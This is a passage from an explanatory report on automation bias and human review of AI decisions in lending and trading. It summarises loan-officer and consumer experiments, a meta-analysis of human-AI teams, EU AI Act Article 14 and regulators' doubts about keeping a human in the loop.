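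Specialists who saw whether the score was above 50 percent were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those who saw no score. They also decided about 7 percent faster than those who saw the exact score.

Giving people less information can help if they use the full score badly. The specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision, so they did best by approving anyone more likely than not to repay. If the AI estimates a 55 percent chance that an applicant will repay, a specialist who gives the AI too little weight might refuse the loan. If the screen shows only that the chance is above 50 percent, the specialist cannot distinguish 55 from 95 and is more likely to approve it.

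The experiment favoured this approach because the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. They could have improved on its recommendations only by luck, so anything that made them follow it more closely would tend to raise their accuracy. But a loan officer who has just interviewed the applicant may need the exact score to decide whether what they learned is enough to change the decision. A simplified display can also hide a fault, since the officer would see no change if a data error raised an applicant's score from 51 to 99 percent.

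The best threshold also depends on what mistakes cost. In the experiment, a correct refusal paid the same as a correct approval, so the natural cut-off was 50 percent. For the lender that earns $1,000 on a good loan and loses $5,000 on a bad one, it would be about 83 percent.

Even with the best display, the specialists were about 6 points less accurate than someone who combined all the information perfectly would be. AI assistance improved men's accuracy nearly four times as much as women's, although the two groups did about equally well without it. The researchers attribute the difference in improvement to men's greater willingness to rely on the AI.

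### Explaining a decision to the applicant

Applicants can also catch a lender's mistakes. *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA by Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), tested whether explanations help them do this. The researchers asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision in each of five cases. Two decisions were right and three were wrong refusals. The participants were consumers, so the results do not show how well bank staff would spot such errors.

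Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The data explanation listed all the information available to the algorithm, said where it came from and compared the applicant with earlier applicants. The factors explanation listed only the information the algorithm had used and how much each item mattered. A third version combined parts of both, and a fourth added the exact rule behind the decision.

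| Error in the decision | Data | Factors | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong information about the applicant | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant information ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who challenged each wrong decision. The data explanation made wrong information slightly harder to spot, perhaps because there was more to read, but it helped people challenge flawed logic much more often. If the two kinds of flawed logic were equally common, people would catch more errors overall with the data explanation than with the factors explanation, unless wrong information caused more than about four times as many errors as flawed logic.

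Participants who also saw the exact rule were worse at challenging all three errors than those who saw only the combined explanation. The researchers suggest that participants checked whether the algorithm had followed the rule but not whether the rule was sensible. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. More than 90 percent of participants accepted the correct decisions whichever explanation they saw, so the extra detail did not reduce false alarms.

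Participants could not sense the difference. Of those who saw the data explanation, 72 percent felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76 to 78 percent in the other groups, which did worse overall. People who learned which factors mattered were better at naming the most important one but less likely to object when the algorithm was wrong.

Participants could directly check only the wrong information, a debt-collection account in the algorithm's data that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In an example of flawed logic, the algorithm refused an applicant because of debt-collection accounts in the past two years, although the person earned £180,000 and used 11 percent of their available credit. The researchers counted this refusal as wrong because their analysis predicted that the person would repay, but some lenders might defend it. The lower scores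 for flawed logic therefore partly reflect participants' disagreement with the researchers.

Every group received an explanation, so the experiment compared the four versions with each other but not with giving no explanation. Three of the five decisions were wrong, and the researchers had warned participants that the algorithm could make errors. Real applicants who expect the lender to be right might challenge fewer mistakes, although they would also have more to gain from a successful challenge.

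### The influence of a human adviser

Bank customers can reject investment advice, so they are a second check after any adviser. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested how a human adviser affects that check at one of Germany's largest savings banks. They built a model that gave advice on investing in personal loans, then let bankers revise the advice and make the final decision. The bankers changed the type of advice significantly but did not make it worse on average.

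The researchers then invited customers at the bank's branches to invest money provided for the experiment. After customers had made their first choices, some received the AI's advice and others the advice that bankers had revised. Some of the second group learned that a banker and an AI had produced the advice, while others heard only about the banker.

Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier investments. They followed it about as closely when they did not know that an AI was involved. Following the advice more closely left customers better off financially.

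The bankers had altered the advice, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of their involvement from the effect of what they recommended. An additional online experiment helped to distinguish the two, and suggested that a human's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice without making them think it was more accurate.

Here the advice was good enough for this comfort to help, but the same comfort could have led more customers to follow bad advice. A bank that adds a human adviser as a safeguard may therefore make customers less likely to check the advice themselves, and will reduce harm only if the adviser catches enough errors to make up for that. Average quality does not show whether the bankers caught enough errors, because it would stay the same if they corrected 10 bad recommendations in every 100 and spoiled 10 equally important good ones.

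### Average results and missed errors

Most of these studies measured whether decisions were better overall, not how many of the system's errors people caught.

| Study | Who made the judgement | What the researchers measured | Did it count errors by type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Loan officers | Profit compared with an estimate for the AI | No |
| *Second Opinions* | LendingClub reviewers | Interest rates and later defaults | No |
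| *The Power of Disagreement* | Loan evaluators | Bad loans granted and good applicants refused | Yes, by outcome |
| Dreyfuss and Hoong | Loan specialists | Share of decisions that matched known repayment | Not in the main result |
| Belton and colleagues | Consumers | Challenges to right and wrong decisions | Yes, by cause |
| Yang and colleagues | Bankers and customers | Quality of advice and how closely customers followed it | No |

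Outcomes are an imperfect way to identify errors in lending. If a model correctly estimates that each of 100 applicants has a 95 percent chance of repaying, about five will still default, even though the officer who approved their loans missed no error. Comparing large groups of loans averages out this luck, but a single default cannot show that an officer should have overridden the model.

A lender could avoid this difficulty by seeding errors. It could add a false debt to the model's input data for some applications, leave the true record in the file, and see whether the officer notices the mismatch. It would then correct the data before making a final decision. The consumer experiment did something similar, and more than nine in ten participants noticed the mismatch. Loan officers may do better because they know the documents, or worse because they review them all day and rarely find anything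 wrong.

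## How far findings transfer between domains

Studies of trading and lending have rarely measured how often staff catch a system's errors, so a bank that wants an estimate has to use one from aviation, driving, medicine or software development. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the bank wants to claim.

### Mechanism, direction and size

The bank might claim only that the same *mechanism* operates in both places. Traders may stop looking at a reliable program when other work competes for their attention, as people did in the flight simulations. It might claim that the effect has the same *direction*, so that staff with the program miss more errors than staff without it. Or it might claim that the effect has the same *size*, so that the difference between the two groups of staff is as large as the difference the aid made in the 1999 flight task.

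Automation can lead people to check less in two settings, yet the share of errors caught can fall in one and rise in the other. Suppose staff at one firm find 90 percent of the errors in the outputs they check, and automation cuts the share they check from 80 to 40 percent. The share of all errors they catch falls from 72 to 36 percent. At a second firm, staff cut back just as much, but the firm also installs an independent alarm that catches 70 percent of the errors they miss. The second firm's share rises from 72 to about 81 percent.

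Claims about the mechanism, direction and size of an effect each need different evidence. To show the mechanism, researchers would have to observe the work, for instance by logging which reports traders open and whether they open fewer when busy. Counting missed errors would not be enough, because several mechanisms can raise the count. To show the direction, researchers would need to compare staff with and without the system on the same cases. To show the size, they would also have to match the errors, failure rate, workload and staff of the real job.

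Effects vary widely in size even within one field. In the coding-agent experiment, programmers fixed between 8 and 75 percent of the silent defects, depending on the task.

The direction of an effect does not always carry over either. Radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight in one experiment but often followed wrong suggestions in another. Nuclear crews' measured situation awareness rose with automation, although laboratory studies had suggested it would fall.

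### What 106 experiments have in common

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

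People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But on average, they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

| Results included | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
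| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

This comparison may slightly exaggerate the loss, because the higher of two noisy scores is often higher partly by chance. Suppose people and the AI are both truly right 70 percent of the time, and each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The higher score will average about 71.7 percent, so a combination that is also right 70 percent of the time will look 1.7 points worse on average.

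The averages are a poor guide to any new task because results varied widely. An estimated 97.7 percent of the variation reflected real differences between results rather than chance (the I² statistic). This implies that the standard deviation of the real differences was about 6.5 times the typical sampling error (the square root of 0.977/0.023).

One study in the collection shows how much the task alone can matter, because it kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks.

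| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. A rough calculation supports this. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be correct on 88 percent of the hotel reviews and 95 percent of the birds. Both tasks therefore left room to improve, but people apparently could not tell when the AI was wrong about a review.

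Explanations, confidence scores and the type of participant made no significant difference on average, but the results varied so much that each may still matter in some cases. The meta-analysis measured overall performance rather than missed errors, and in more than 95 percent of the human-AI combinations a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Its findings therefore apply more to loan officers than to people who monitor trading programs.

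Automation bias also depends on the circumstances. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) draws on earlier reviews to list its likely causes, including the interface, the workload, the complexity of the task, the user's training and whether the user is accountable for the outcome. The list shows what to compare between two workplaces, but not how much each factor matters. For example, it includes accountability, but making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect in a simulator.

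### Six kinds of work compared

Jobs differ in ways that should affect how people miss errors. The table is approximate, especially on how often systems are wrong, because researchers have no common measure of error rates across these jobs.

| Work | Time to intervene | How often the system is wrong | Feedback on a missed error | Ease of checking | Can the harm be undone? | Operator's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
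| Flying | Seconds to minutes | Rarely | Usually during the flight | Often easy, using a second instrument | Only while the crew can regain control | Years, with simulator practice |
| Supervised driving | Seconds | Rarely, but more in some situations | Immediate | Easy to see the road, hard to predict the car | Not after a crash | Ordinary licence |
| Medical reading | Minutes or longer | Rarely misses disease, since few scans show any | Months or years | Hard, needs expert judgement | Partly, if later tests find the disease | Years |
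| Supervising coding agents | Seconds to days | Varies widely by task | Seconds if a test fails, otherwise weeks or never | Hard for silent defects | Often for edits, less often for deleted files or sent emails | None to years |
| Trading | Seconds to minutes | Rarely, per order | Minutes for a runaway order | Easy for totals, impractical order by order | Unfilled orders, yes; completed trades, usually at a cost | Varies by firm |
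| Lending | Minutes to days | Hard to establish | Months for loans granted, usually never for refusals | Easy for documents, hard for predictions | Refusals, often; loans, only if the borrower repays | Varies by firm |

### Inferences about trading

Findings about divided attention should carry over to trading, with the same mechanism and probably the same direction of effect, because people who monitor trading programs have other work, errors are rare, and most alerts turn out to be harmless. Findings about wrong frames should carry over too, since someone who sees a sudden loss has to work out which program caused it. Knight Capital's staff, for example, acted on a wrong diagnosis and made the problem worse.

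The catch rates should not carry over. Automatic limits stop many obvious errors before anyone sees them, so people are probably left with the plausible ones. A catch rate from an experiment with obvious errors would be too high.

Findings about lost manual skill may matter less for stopping a trading program than for landing an aircraft. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot still has to fly, but a trader who halts an algorithm doesn't have to keep trading. The trader may still need skill to sell an unwanted position without moving the price too far.

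To decide how much to spend on safeguards, a firm needs to know how much automation slows people down, not just that it does. At Knight's average loss of about $10 million a minute, a 15-second delay would cost $2.5 million and a five-minute delay $50 million.

### Inferences about lending

Reading medical images is probably the closest comparison to lending. In both, a trained person judges one case at a time with advice from a model, and may wait months to learn the outcome. Findings on startle and emergency takeovers have little relevance to a loan officer who has half an hour for each applicant.

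Double counting should carry over from radiology to lending. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment even though both were based on the same scan, and loan officers and models often use the same application. The effort of rejecting advice should also matter in lending if officers must justify each override in writing.

It is harder to predict whether loan officers will follow a model too much or too little, because radiologists did both in different experiments. The meta-analysis suggests that when the model predicts repayment better than the officer, their joint decisions will often be worse than the model's alone. If the officer has information the model lacks, the joint decisions could instead be better, and the loan studies are broadly consistent with this.

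In monitoring experiments, noticing a failure can restore an operator's attention. This may not carry over to lending, because a loan officer who upholds a model's wrong refusal never finds out it was wrong. Officers do hear about loans they granted that go bad. Over time, this one-sided feedback could make them more willing to accept the model's refusals than its approvals, even if the model is equally reliable on both.

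### What EU law assumes about awareness

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, a provider must supply such a system in a way that lets its overseers understand its limits, detect anomalies and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias.

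Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

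Most systems already in use on those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that introduces a credit model in 2026 could keep using it after December 2027 without complying with Article 14, as long as it makes no such change. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

The wording on awareness is based on the assumption that people who know about automation bias can resist it, which experiments support only modestly. Vicente and Matute tested a general warning, which helped in one experiment but hardly at all in the next. The training in Skitka's experiment reduced only commission errors.

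Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the party with the duty controls only some of the causes. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, who designs the interface and writes the instructions. But the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, decides how many cases each person reviews and how much training they get. A separate article requires deployers to choose competent, trained overseers with enough authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers still share the duty.

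They also warn that providers may try to meet the duty by just displaying a notice. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, it should require measures that actually reduce the bias. Such measures could make people reject too much correct output, which would harm the deployer and the applicants whose cases the system had handled correctly.

Proving a breach would be difficult. One mistaken approval does not show automation bias, and a court is unlikely to commission an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine records such as the time spent on each decision. But approving quickly may be sensible when a case is simple or errors are rare, so timing alone would be weak evidence.

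People sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the provider of a hiring system considers the system unfair if it selects any group at less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 percent, which fails the test. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably consider the result fair. Whether that overseer missed an error depends on which standard applies.

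### Doubts among banks and market regulators

Banks have begun to question whether a person can usefully check what an AI agent does. In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that agentic AI challenged the idea of a *human in the loop*, a person who approves or reviews a system's actions. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

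The Bank of England also runs an AI Consortium with members from finance, technology companies and universities. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members said in February that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and use them in dealings with the market. They discussed whether agents could act too fast for kill switches and escalation procedures. Some worried that a kill switch could halt payments along with the faulty system.

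These are the participants' opinions, not measurements or Bank policy. Firms also have a financial interest in doing less manual review. Still, the low rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands suggests that the problem is real.

In May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which represents market regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI. According to IOSCO's announcement, it includes a list of risk areas, tools for examining matters such as governance and recordkeeping, and indicators for tracking how firms use AI (Mondo Visione, *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit*, 2026). The toolkit covers AI agents as well as older machine-learning models, but it is not binding (Regulation Tomorrow, *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets*, 2026).

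The announcement does not discuss human review. *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, an article by the software vendor ipushpull, says the toolkit distinguishes four levels of human involvement. A person may decide everything, approve each step, monitor the system and intervene if necessary, or let it act without real-time review. The vendor built its own product around the same four levels, so it has an interest in presenting them as the standard.

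A firm can be at several levels at once. For example, a trader may approve a parent order, then only monitor the algorithm that splits it into thousands of child orders. The level describes a procedure but doesn't show how well that procedure works.

### Checking each decision or the whole process

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think having people check individual outputs is inadequate for managing generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process, as firms would for work done without AI. Ben Green, a critic of human-oversight rules, makes a related proposal for government. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, he would require institutions to justify and evaluate an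 AI system and submit it to democratic review.

Someone responsible for the whole process can change what causes people to miss errors, such as heavy workloads or too many useless alerts. They can also add automatic limits that work when nobody is watching. A reviewer who sees one case at a time usually can't do either, but may still get the blame.

Good average performance does not help an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses. A person reviewing the case may learn something not in the data and correct the decision before it does harm. Reviewing individual actions is also most valuable when they cannot be undone. And if the committee responsible for a process never sees a case, there may be no one who takes responsibility for it in practice.

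The best choice depends partly on whether errors share a cause. Suppose a lender's model makes 10,000 decisions a month, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 20 of the errors. If each reviewer only corrects the case at hand, 80 errors get through every month. If half the errors come from one faulty data feed, someone who compares the corrections could find and repair it. That would leave 50 errors a month, and 40 would get through at the same catch rate. If every error has a different cause, comparing corrections won't reveal a shared fault to repair, and the lender depends on its reviewers to catch errors case by case.

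The person responsible for the process would also need to know how many errors the reviewers miss. If this lender counted only corrections, it would put the model's error rate at 0.2 percent when the true rate was 1 percent. It could get a better estimate by thoroughly rechecking a random sample of decisions, and measure the reviewers' catch rate directly by inserting known errors among the decisions they review.
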